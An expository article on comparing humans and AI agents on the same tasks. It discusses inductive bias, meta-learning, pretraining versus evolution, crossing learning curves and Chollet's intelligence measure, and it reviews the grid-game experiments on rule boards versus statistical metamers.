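# Comparing human and artificial learners on the same task: unequal training and what a fair comparison requires

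## The learners, their training and the questions a comparison can ask

Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers often give people and artificial agents the same task and compare their performance. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) compared the scores of people and an artificial agent on a grid game. The people played 24 boards of the unfamiliar game without any training. The agent had already played a million rounds and had no experience of anything else.

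Some researchers compare humans and artificial systems to find out how capable a system is. Others want to know whether the system could serve as a model of human learning, and a high score alone is of little use to them. In both cases, the meaning of the scores depends on the training and experience each learner had before the test.

### Tasks, biases and kinds of training

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) borrow a textbook definition of learning, under which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task, by some chosen measure, improves with experience. Their running example is a biologist who has discovered an insect species, measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Predicting lengths for this one species is a *task*. The *task distribution* is the family of such tasks, here covering all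 insect species, together with their probabilities. The species' average lengths follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals within a species vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

A *held-out task* is one that the learner did not meet in training but that comes from the same distribution, such as measuring another insect species. An *out-of-distribution task* comes from a different distribution, such as measuring snakes when the learner has only measured insects. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) created this kind of difference in arithmetic by training networks on remainders after division by the numbers 1 to 20 and testing them on the numbers 21 to 40. Using either label requires knowing what the learner was trained on. An experimenter can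 list every board an agent has played but not every task an adult has met, so calling a task out-of-distribution for people is always partly a guess.

Learners can generalise from the same data in different ways. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine a learner who is told that the string 1,2 → 3 is valid and has to name another valid string. One learner might offer 3,4 → 5, continuing along the number line, while another might offer 3,4 → 3, staying close to the characters already seen. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980, who also proved, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, that an algorithm without inductive bias can do no better than memorise.

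The insect example illustrates how much a bias can change a prediction. A biologist who knows nothing about other species would predict the average of the three specimens, 14.3 cm. One who knows the distribution should adjust that prediction towards 10 cm. Probability theory weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance, which is 1/9 for the distribution and 1/4 for each specimen. The three lengths add up to 43 cm, so the prediction is (10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4), or about 13.8 cm. After the first specimen alone, the two predictions would have been further apart, at 16 and 14.2 cm. Bias matters most when data are few, as they are for a person playing the first board of a new game.

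A system can acquire knowledge like the biologist's knowledge of other species through *meta-learning*, which means training it on many related tasks so that it learns a new task of the same family quickly. The training runs in two loops. In the version that Binz and colleagues describe, a neural network in the fast inner loop reads the lengths of specimens from one species in sequence and predicts the length of the next. The slow outer loop moves through many species and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the lengths that came next. Once the outer loop ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new species only through what it reads.

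What the system learns in the outer loop depends on the tasks. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with problems in which a system must decide whether a picture belongs to a category. If shape consistently determines membership, the system should develop a bias towards shape, whereas relabelling the pictures by colour should lead it to develop a bias towards colour. The design of the system matters too, and Kumar and colleagues use the term *meta-inductive bias* for a meta-learner's own preference for acquiring some learning strategies over others.

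*Pretraining* is training on broad material before anyone has chosen a specific task. A large language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of them, and a user may later ask it to translate a sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, treats pretraining as an outer loop and the model's use of its prompt as an inner loop. It calls the inner loop in-context learning, which doesn't change the model's weights.

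*Cold testing* means testing a learner on a task without prior training on that task or its distribution. The people in the grid game were tested cold, but they still brought their *prior experience*, meaning everything a learner encountered before the study began. Machine-learning researchers call a test "zero-shot" when the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. Such a test need not be cold, since the pretraining text may have included many similar tasks. Brown and colleagues leave open, in a footnote, whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training.

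### What counts as training

Comparative psychologists, who test the minds of different animal species, face a similar problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which applies their methods to artificial agents, says that an experimenter must consider a participant's evolutionary and developmental history, previous training and familiarity with the set-up before interpreting a result. The corresponding list for people and artificial agents is roughly as follows.

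| Stage | People | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the individual learner exists | Evolution | Choice of architecture, hyperparameter search |
| Before the study | Childhood, schooling | Pretraining |
| In the study, before the test | Practice trials | Task training |
| At the test | Instructions | Prompt |

The entries in a row play similar parts, though they can differ enormously in amount, and the pairing in the top row is loose.

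Evolution is the hardest part of human training to count. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) likens it to a pre-trained model that each brain receives at the start, and therefore questions whether people really learn without supervision. It also argues that machine-learning researchers underestimate how much stimulation and correction infants get. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) points out that a network typically starts from scratch on still, single-channel data such as labelled photographs, whereas people take in a continuous stream through several senses, most of it without labels. Models can also have an advantage. According to *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), a model may learn from the recorded decisions of a vast number of people, while a person learns mostly from their own decisions and those of a handful of others.

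Schooling adds practice with symbols and rules. Griffiths and colleagues mention that children encounter symbolic systems in formal education, among other places, and caution that pretraining a language model on computer code is not a realistic substitute for that education. Hobbies also provide relevant experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that a person trying a new video game has usually spent many hours playing others.

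Instructions and practice trials are also training, though a tiny amount by comparison, and experimenters treat them as such. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants judged four practice portraits and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then judged 20 more without feedback, so that they could not learn from the answers during the measurement. People can still gain experience during a test without being told the correct answers. A player who reaches the last of 24 boards, for example, has already played 23 others.

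For agents, the less visible training happens through the developer, who usually chooses the architecture (the layout of the network's units and connections) knowing what has worked on similar problems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the ability to handle those new to both the system and its developer. An agent can have the first ability without the second because its developer has put knowledge of the task into the design.

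Hyperparameter search does the same thing more mechanically. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of each learning step, that the developer fixes before training starts. Kumar and colleagues tried different values for three of them, scored each combination on a separate set of boards, and retrained the agent with the best combination. Those boards therefore shaped the agent, although this is good practice and the final test boards stayed unseen. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) make the same point about prompts in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. In their view, if a developer shows a model five examples but chose the prompt's wording by testing it on a thousand others, the fair comparison is with a method that learns from all 1,005.

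Pretraining can come close to task training even if no one copies test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for cases where developers use what they know about a test while training a model. They may add question-and-answer material to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of texts by checking which one raises benchmark scores. The paper does not treat this as cheating, but it means that two models, or a model and a person, can take the same test with very different amounts of preparation for its format.

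The prompt is the easiest part to equalise. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the human participants, plus a note on how to format its replies. *CogGym* (2026) does this at scale, converting psychological experiments into prompts that contain the participants' instructions, stimuli and response options. Brown and colleagues considered the comparison with people fairest when the model gets one worked example, or in some cases none, partly because online workers commonly get a single demonstration of a task. These methods equalise only the bottom row of the table.

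### Three questions about the same scores

Researchers can ask whether humans or machines score higher, which of them learn from less training, or whether both prefer the same generalisations. They can use one set of data to answer all three questions, but unequal training affects the answers differently.

For someone who only needs the task done, the score is enough and the training history doesn't matter. *On the Measure of Intelligence* accepts this but objects to treating the score as a sign of wider ability. That inference is reasonable for people, because a person who plays chess well must have acquired the skill with general abilities that also serve elsewhere. It fails for a machine that acquired the skill in a different way. The paper's example is a lookup table that stores the right action for a dense sample of situations and, in a new situation, copies the action from the nearest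 stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would generalise only to situations close to those it had stored. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a test, from *competence*, the knowledge or capacity it has. When training is unequal, the performance result remains valid, but the inference to competence is weaker. It is weakened least when the learner with less practice wins, because practice cannot then explain the gap, although prior experience still might.

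*Sample efficiency*, or how little training a learner needs to reach a given performance, is more vulnerable to unequal training because training is the quantity being measured. Suppose one biologist has studied a thousand insect species and another has studied none, and the experienced one can make good predictions about a new species after seeing a single specimen. The experienced biologist learned from less than the novice if we count only specimens of the new species, but from far more if we count every insect either of them has ever measured. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* considers the objection that comparisons of learning speed are meaningless because people have so much prior experience. It agrees that people have this head start, and replies that the goal is to give machines the same one. That reply is fair, but it shifts the comparison from learning methods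 to learners together with their histories.

Cold testing also measures only the start of a person's *learning curve*, which plots performance against the amount of training. It does not measure how fast the person would improve over a thousand boards or where their performance would level off.

Shared inductive biases show up more in the pattern of learners' results than in their overall scores. A person and an agent may differ widely in accuracy and still find the same problems hard, or make the same choice wherever the data leave the answer open. Unequal practice would do little harm to this comparison if it lowered one learner's scores evenly, but training seldom acts evenly. It can create a preference, as when the choice of labels produces a bias towards shape or colour. It can also hide one, because after a million boards the evidence has settled many points that a beginner must still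 decide by inclination. Bencomo and colleagues call the amount of data a learner needs a clear signature of its inductive bias, which links shared biases to sample efficiency. Comparing those amounts reveals bias only if the count starts at a comparable point for both learners.

### Human-level and human-like

Whether a system is human-level and whether it is human-like are different questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) call a system *human-level* if it matches or exceeds human accuracy. A *human-like* system responds as people do, with similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. Neither implies the other. A program may solve mathematical problems as reliably as people by methods no person uses, and a less accurate program may go wrong on the same problems as people.

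Claims of human-likeness therefore need more evidence than a score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes combining the gap in accuracy with a comparison of error patterns and response times, because systems with similar overall scores may fail in systematically different ways. Even a close match on all of these measures would show only that the behaviour is similar. Ying and colleagues allow that a system could reach human-like judgements through internal representations quite unlike ours.

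Extra task training tends to raise a system's accuracy, but it can also make the system less like human beginners by removing the mistakes they make. An agent trained for a million rounds may differ from novices simply because it is no longer a novice. Whether that matters depends on the task. Ying and colleagues remark that copying human errors may even be counterproductive in theorem proving. When the task is to judge whether a joke is funny, however, people's responses are the only standard for a correct answer.

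## Why test behaviour does not separate inductive bias from experience

When an agent with a million rounds of practice plays differently from a person with none, the cause could be the practice, a difference in inductive bias, or both. Test scores cannot show which, even if both learners reason without error.

### Different histories, identical behaviour

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner combines what it already believes with new data. The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every hypothesis it considers. It multiplies each of these by the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*:

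P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The prior represents inductive bias. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their likelihoods are the same, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

Suppose a learner has to predict the flips of a bent coin. The hypotheses are the coin's possible probabilities of heads. A convenient prior over them is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of heads and tails. Beta(1, 1) treats every probability of heads as equally likely, while Beta(10, 2) favours coins that mostly land heads. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + h, b + t), and the learner expects heads on the next flip with probability (a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

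Suppose Ada starts with a Beta(1,1) prior on a coin's probability of heads and sees 18 heads and 2 tails. Ben starts with Beta(10,2) and sees 9 heads and 1 tail. Both end at Beta(19,3) and give heads a probability of 19/22, or about 86%. If they then see the same flips, their predictions for this coin will stay identical however long the test lasts. Even if the prior's parameters must be positive whole numbers, 57 combinations of prior and data lead to Beta(19,3). An experimenter who knew which flips a learner had seen could subtract them and recover the prior, but no such record exists for an adult.

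An experimenter can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a difference in training for a difference in inductive bias. Cleo has the same prior as Ada but has not seen any flips. She gives heads a probability of 50%, against Ada's 86%. If both now see one tail, Cleo drops to 33% and Ada only to 83%. The experimenter might conclude that Ada has a stubborn bias towards heads and that Cleo changes her mind quickly, when they differ only in their training.

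Ben's prior could also have come from earlier data. Someone who started with Beta(1,1) last week and then saw nine heads and one tail would have Beta(10,2) today. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether data arrive all at once or in instalments, so whether a preference counts as bias or as experience depends on which point we treat as the start of learning. Cold testing reveals something about the biases people bring into the laboratory, but not how much of those biases they were born with.

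Real people and networks only approximate Bayes' rule, and they leave traces that the coin model leaves out, such as the memory Ada might have of seeing 20 flips. Researchers can also look for pairs of tasks on which different biases predict opposite results. But many combinations of bias and experience could produce the same match or mismatch in predictions on one task.

### Learning curves that cross

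Testing at a single point can also mislead, because the learner that does better after one amount of training may do worse after another. In machine learning, learning curves usually plot error on new cases against the amount of training. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. His curves measured recall of the same material, and studies of human productivity also follow repetitions of the same task. A human learning curve and a network's may therefore measure different things.

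Two learning curves can cross even when both track the same measure. For example, if one learner's error after n examples is 0.4n^-0.1 and another's is 1.0n^-0.3, the first has the lower error up to about 98 examples and the second has the lower error after that.

| Training examples | Early leader's error | Late leader's error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

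The curves cross where n^0.2 = 2.5, so n = 2.5^5, or about 98 examples. A researcher who stopped at 24 examples would pick the learner with the lower error at that point, while one who continued to a million would pick the other learner, whose error is by then six times lower.

Unequal training removes even this much information. In the grid game, people had roughly 24 units of practice and the agent had roughly 1,000,000. If the person has the early leader's curve and the agent the late leader's, the person's error is 0.29 and the agent's is 0.016. If we swap the curves, the person's error is 0.39 and the agent's is 0.10. The agent wins either way, so its win doesn't show which of them learns faster from equal practice.

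Which learner is more sample-efficient also depends on the target error. To reach an error of 0.3, the early leader needs about 18 examples and the late leader 55. To reach 0.2, the early leader needs 1,024 and the late leader 214.

Such crossings are common among machine learners. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with little data, and decision trees did better with a lot. Some of the datasets may have been too small to show a crossing. In another comparison they cite, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. The exponents in the example are also realistic, since one large study of neural networks found values between -0.07 and -0.35 across translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition. However, Viering and Loog treat power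 laws only as a good candidate for the shape of the curve.

Developers run into this problem when they choose among methods. One common procedure, successive halving, trains many candidates briefly, discards the worse half and gives the rest more training. According to *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, this procedure almost always finds the best or second-best learner when the candidates' curves rarely cross, but succeeds less often when they cross frequently.

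None of this evidence shows that the learning curves of people and networks cross on any particular task. To find out, a researcher has to test both after several different amounts of training. Averaging each curve into a single score would not help, because a learner that starts well and one that finishes well can have the same average.

### Meta-learning as learning a prior

So far each learner's prior has been fixed in advance, but a meta-learner acquires its prior in training, from the tasks its developers choose. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* for a widely used method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

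MAML searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. For each training task, it copies the current starting weights and adjusts the copy with one or a few steps of gradient descent, which are small changes that reduce the error on a handful of examples. It then measures the copy's error on other examples of the same task and shifts the starting weights so that future copies will do better. A MAML network differs from an ordinary network only in its starting weights. As *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, those weights must therefore encode the biases that make it learn quickly.

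Starting weights can act as a prior because a learner that takes only a few steps stays close to where it began. In the insect example, suppose a learner's first guess is 10 cm, the average over all species, and each step covers half the remaining distance to the three specimens' average of 14.3 cm. Its guess moves to 12.2 cm, then 13.25 cm, and after three steps 13.8 cm, the same answer as Bayes' rule. Grant and colleagues show that this match is exact for linear regression with squared error. Stopping early produces the most probable weights under a bell-curve prior centred on the starting weights, with a width that depends on the size and number of the steps. MAML then amounts to *empirical Bayes*, estimating the prior itself from many tasks. The correspondence is looser in other networks.

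Binz and colleagues reach a similar result for networks that adapt through what they read, without changing their weights. They rely on a 1975 theorem that, averaged over a task distribution, no prediction method gives the next observation a higher log-probability than Bayesian inference with that distribution as its prior. The outer loop trains the network to maximise this average log-probability, and so pushes it towards Bayesian inference. To reach it, the network must be large enough to represent the right predictions, and training must find them. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find them, but in practice it often does.

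The best evidence for that comes from *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which used 14 kinds of task simple enough to have a known optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently at first and then converged on nearly the same strategy. In one of the bandit tasks, the experimenters drew the payoff probabilities from Beta(1,1), which in effect gave the network Ada's prior. The theory implies that drawing them from Beta(10,2) would have given it Ben's.

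Some researchers use this effect deliberately. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths sampled artificial languages from a model that favours simple rules, then meta-trained a network on them. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the procedure to concepts. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only to build a model with chosen biases, and do not claim that people acquired their biases in this way.

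Two groups of critics doubt that the network takes on the chosen prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, varied whether the training favoured simple or complex languages. If the network copied the prior, training that favoured complex languages should have made it generalise worse, but it could generalise just as well. Training on one language could help as much as training on 5,000, provided that the language forced the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that cannot count in this way. They accept that MAML learns a prior, but argue that this prior need not resemble the task distribution.

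The other objection concerns the number of steps. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) noticed that McCoy and Griffiths let their network pass through the data for a new language only 6 to 15 times. With 55 passes the network overfitted, meaning that its error on the training strings fell while its error on new strings rose. An insect learner that kept taking steps would likewise end up at 14.3 cm, with no trace of its first guess. Tarshish and colleagues also tested the network on a language in which every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 of each letter, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 38 of each, but it failed on longer strings, which a learner that had grasped the rule would have handled at any length.

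These objections are strong against the claim that MAML installs a particular prior in a language learner, but weaker against the results of Mikulik and colleagues, whose networks don't adapt by gradient descent and whose behaviour can be checked against a known optimum. In both cases, the trained network's bias depended on its training tasks and architecture, and for MAML also on the amount of adaptation. A trained agent may therefore generalise differently from people because the experimenter's task distribution differs from the one people grew up with. If the agent and people generalise alike, the similarity may also come from the training tasks.

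### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The computer scientist François Chollet tried to build both bias and experience into the measurement itself. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from the training to the test. For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is

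skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full definition averages this over possible courses of training and over tasks and gives more weight to tasks the researcher considers more valuable.

Chollet defines the terms with *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. He measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. *Priors* are the fraction of that program's information that the system has before training. *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution still missing given the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly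 in training. It is zero if that training program already works well enough at the test.

Suppose a person and an agent reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult for both to generalise on. The person has priors of 0.6 and gains 0.1 from experience, while the agent has priors of 0.1 and gains 0.6. The formula's denominator, priors plus experience, is 0.7 for both, so they are equally efficient. Counting only experience would make the person appear six times as efficient. The formula avoids this error, but it needs a value for priors, which is the hardest term to obtain for people.

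| Term | Can researchers measure it for people? |
|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, with a test |
| Required standard, value of the task | The researcher chooses them |
| Experience | Partly: researchers can count trials, but not how much new information each trial gave the person |
| Priors | No: they can only choose tasks that limit the role of prior knowledge |
| Generalisation difficulty | Not directly: it depends on the person's initial state and on the shortest solution |

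Algorithmic complexity is in general uncomputable, so nobody can calculate exact values even for machines, though a developer can inspect an agent's code and starting weights. An adult's "priors" in the formula include everything relevant the person learned before the study, as well as anything innate.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. It proposes tests that assume only *core knowledge*, the basic expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry that some developmental psychologists consider innate. Such tests would exclude language, learned symbols such as arrows, and familiar games such as chess. Both learners should be able to reach the same fixed standard, and the one that needs less experience to reach it counts as more intelligent. Fixing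 the standard is necessary, but when learning curves cross, the result can depend on which standard is chosen. The paper also suggests estimating generalisation difficulty from human performance, which could help to rank tasks but would be circular in a comparison that includes people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Comparing learners requires only this weaker claim.

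### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution and childhood

According to a popular argument, pretraining can give a machine a head start comparable to people's priors, even if nobody can measure those priors. People come to a new task already shaped by evolution and childhood, as a pretrained model is by its pretraining, so on this view a fair comparison would count only what each learns afterwards.

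Much of the support for this view comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from innate structure. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Colts walk within hours of birth. Often the innate structure helps the animal learn. Young rats, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but what the map contains depends on the place. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds human examples, such as recognising face-like shapes in the womb.

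Zador describes learning within a lifetime as an inner loop nested in the outer loop of evolution, which works over generations. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both loops. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for such training as "supervised learning". On this view, comparing a network's training examples with a child's lessons leaves out most of the data behind the child's abilities.

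AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy applies the idea to language models in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), where he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He argues that a model's billions of weights need a great deal of information before it can learn from more natural kinds of feedback, and that developers get this information from internet documents because they will not rerun evolution. This argument supports the claim that pretraining solves the same practical problem as evolution, but it does not show that the two provide similar knowledge.

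Zador's account gives reason to think that pretraining can pass on far more detail than evolution can. The human genome has about three billion letters and can hold at most about 1 GB. A complete list of the brain's roughly 10^14 connections, at 37 bits each, would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, around half a million times as much. Genes must therefore specify general rules for wiring a brain, a limit Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to model how a comparatively simple genome can produce complex circuits that work with minimal learning. Pretraining has no such bottleneck. A developer who adapts a pretrained model normally starts with all of its weights, and GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 GB at two bytes each.

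The size of the head start thus depends on what we count. Evolution drew on the lives of an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, which would far exceed the experience in any pretraining text. If we count only what reaches the newborn, the limit is the genome's 1 GB, far less than a large model's weights. Neither count measures how much of the information is relevant to a given task, which Chollet's formula requires.

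Pretraining also differs from evolution in the information it provides. *On the Measure of Intelligence* notes that evolution can record only features of the world that matter for survival and remain stable over long periods. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for a puzzle invented last year, but pretraining text can include that puzzle, discussions of it and thousands of similar puzzles. Much of the text also records what people have learned, which makes pretraining closer to schooling than to genetic inheritance.

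In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. He points out that animals collectively take billions of learning steps within one generation, and that what they learn disappears when they die. This weakens the analogy between pretraining and evolution, but pretraining could still be compared to childhood, because a model also accumulates what it learns. Childhood is a poor match in other ways, since a child also learns by acting and being corrected.

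Pretraining is therefore a reasonable counterpart to evolution and childhood when the question is how quickly a model or a person, each with all its advantages, can learn something new. But it does not equalise their priors, so it cannot isolate the learning method as the cause of a difference. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Even if that is right for a given task, the gap could come from how models learn, what people inherit, or what people experience before they see the task.

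## Trained agents against untrained people: the tile-revealing experiments

An agent can do well on rule-based tasks without learning the rule, because it may instead learn patterns that the rule produces. Testing it on more tasks of the same family does not show which it learned, since either would raise its score. Kumar and colleagues designed their grid game to distinguish the two, and later ran two more studies of the same kind. Each study compared boards that follow a rule with boards that have similar patterns but no rule. On average, people did better on the rule boards and agents did better on the others.

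Kumar and colleagues concluded that people and agents have different inductive biases. But only the agents had practised, so the two halves of the result may have different causes.

### Boards with a rule and boards without

The game uses a 7 by 7 grid with one red tile showing at the start. Each click uncovers a red or a blue tile, and the round ends once all the red tiles are showing. The score is the number of blue tiles uncovered, so a lower score is better.

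Kumar and colleagues generated the rule boards with a grammar, a set of instructions for growing a shape step by step from a starting tile. A chain grows in a straight line by one tile at each end. A tree grows by adding two tiles at right angles to each other and never fills a two-by-two square. A loop grows by adding two-by-two squares. After each step, the shape stops growing with probability one half or if it has run out of room.

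The boards without a rule came from a neural network. Kumar and colleagues showed it rule boards with one tile masked and trained it to predict that tile's colour from the other 48. After 10,000 passes through all the possible rule boards, its predictions were correct about 99% of the time. They then used the network to generate new boards by Gibbs sampling, which draws from a complicated distribution by redrawing one variable at a time. Starting from a grid of random colours, they masked each of the 49 tiles in random order and recoloured it red with the probability the network gave. They repeated this sweep 20 times to produce each board.

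These boards are called the *null distribution* in the first study and were later called *task metamers*, after a term from vision science for colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of wavelengths. To check the match, Kumar and colleagues compared the number of red and blue tiles, the number of neighbouring tiles with matching colours, and the number of matching triples (a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour). They found no significant difference in any of these counts.

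Suppose, as a smaller example, that the grid is 3 by 3 and the red starting tile is in the centre. On rule boards, the other two red tiles always form a straight line with it, across or down. On null boards, they are any two of the four tiles next to the centre. Every board has three red tiles, six pairs of neighbouring tiles that match in colour and six that don't. A player who knows only that the red tiles touch the centre will uncover 1.33 blue tiles on average on both kinds of board. A player who knows the line rule will average 0.5 on rule boards, because the first click shows which way the line runs. Knowing the rule doesn't help on null boards. Doing better on rule boards than on null boards is therefore a sign that a player uses the rule.

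### Opposite results for people and agents

Kumar and colleagues recruited 25 people online for each kind of board and gave each person 24 boards. Points did not affect pay, but players had to find every red tile before moving on, so careless clicking slowed them down.

Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next. It earned 1 point for a red tile and 10 for the last red tile. It lost 1 point for a blue tile and 2 for clicking a tile that was already showing. One agent trained for a million rounds on rule boards, and another did the same on null boards. Each then played held-out boards of the type it had trained on.

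People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule boards than on the null boards. They improved over the 24 boards in both groups, but more on the rule boards. Some null boards happened to have shapes the grammar could have produced. People did better on these than on the other null boards, but the agents did not. On one chain board, people never left the line once they had worked out that it was a chain, while the agents kept clicking blue tiles beside it.

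The agents did better on the null boards, which gives a double dissociation. The timing of correct clicks also differed. On rule boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a round than in the first, as they would if they first identified the shape and then followed it, whereas the agents' rate fell. On null boards, only the agents' rate rose.

However, people beat this agent on both kinds of board, and it did worse than even a simple heuristic that clicks a random tile next to a known red one. Its first layer received 49 inputs with no indication of which tiles were neighbours. Shuffling the tile positions in the same way on every board would have left the agent's problem equally hard, but people could no longer have seen the shapes. A large part of the original gap may therefore have come from differences in how well each learner could perceive the grid's layout.

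Kumar and colleagues addressed this by replacing the first layer with a convolutional one, which processes each tile together with its surroundings. The new agent had fewer adjustable weights, yet it beat both the heuristic and the people on null boards. People still beat it on rule boards. This comparison is the more informative one because neither learner was better overall.

The convolutional layer changed what the agent learned from the same boards and rewards, which illustrates *meta-inductive bias*, a meta-learner's preference for some strategies over others. According to Kumar and colleagues, standard recurrent agents have a meta-inductive bias towards statistical patterns over simple rules. They explicitly leave open whether a bias towards rules can be meta-learned, and suggest that other architectures might acquire one, as might a simple architecture in a much richer training environment.

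### Eight rules and their metamers

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) tested how general the result was by using eight rules and building separate metamers for each. Fifty people played each of the resulting 16 kinds of board, 800 in all. Four of the rules came from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on what simple neural networks cannot easily learn. These rules produce boards with a random 3 by 3 pattern that appears twice (copy), a mirror line (symmetry), a rectangle, or a closed loop (connected). The other four produce trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags.

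The recurrent agent now had a convolutional layer from the start and trained for two million rounds on one kind of board. To adjust for differences between boards, the researchers ran the neighbour heuristic 1,000 times on each one and measured how many standard deviations better or worse each player did than the heuristic's average on that board.

Averaged over the eight rules, people again did better on rule boards and agents did better on metamers, but the results for individual rules are less uniform. The table draws on the preprint of the same title by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022).

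| Rule | People did better on | Recurrent agent did better on | Winner on the rule boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Rule boards | Metamers | People |
| Connected | Rule boards | Metamers | People |
| Pyramid | Rule boards | Metamers | People |
| Symmetry | No clear difference | Metamers | No clear difference |
| Zigzag | Rule boards | No clear difference | People |
| Tree | Rule boards | No clear difference | Agent |
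| Rectangle | Rule boards | Rule boards | People |
| Cross | Rule boards | Rule boards | No clear difference |

Only the copy, connected and pyramid rules produced a full double dissociation. People did not clearly benefit from symmetry, perhaps because it was hard to recognise in this game. For rectangles and crosses, the agent also did better on rule boards than on metamers, and for crosses this difference was larger for the agent than for people.

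According to the text of both versions, people beat the agent on the rule boards for every rule except cross. The preprint's table supports this for only five rules, and the agent won on tree boards. On metamers, the agent beat people for every rule except cross, but its average lead across all eight rules was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The broad pattern is real but has several exceptions, and how strong it looks depends on the choice of rules.

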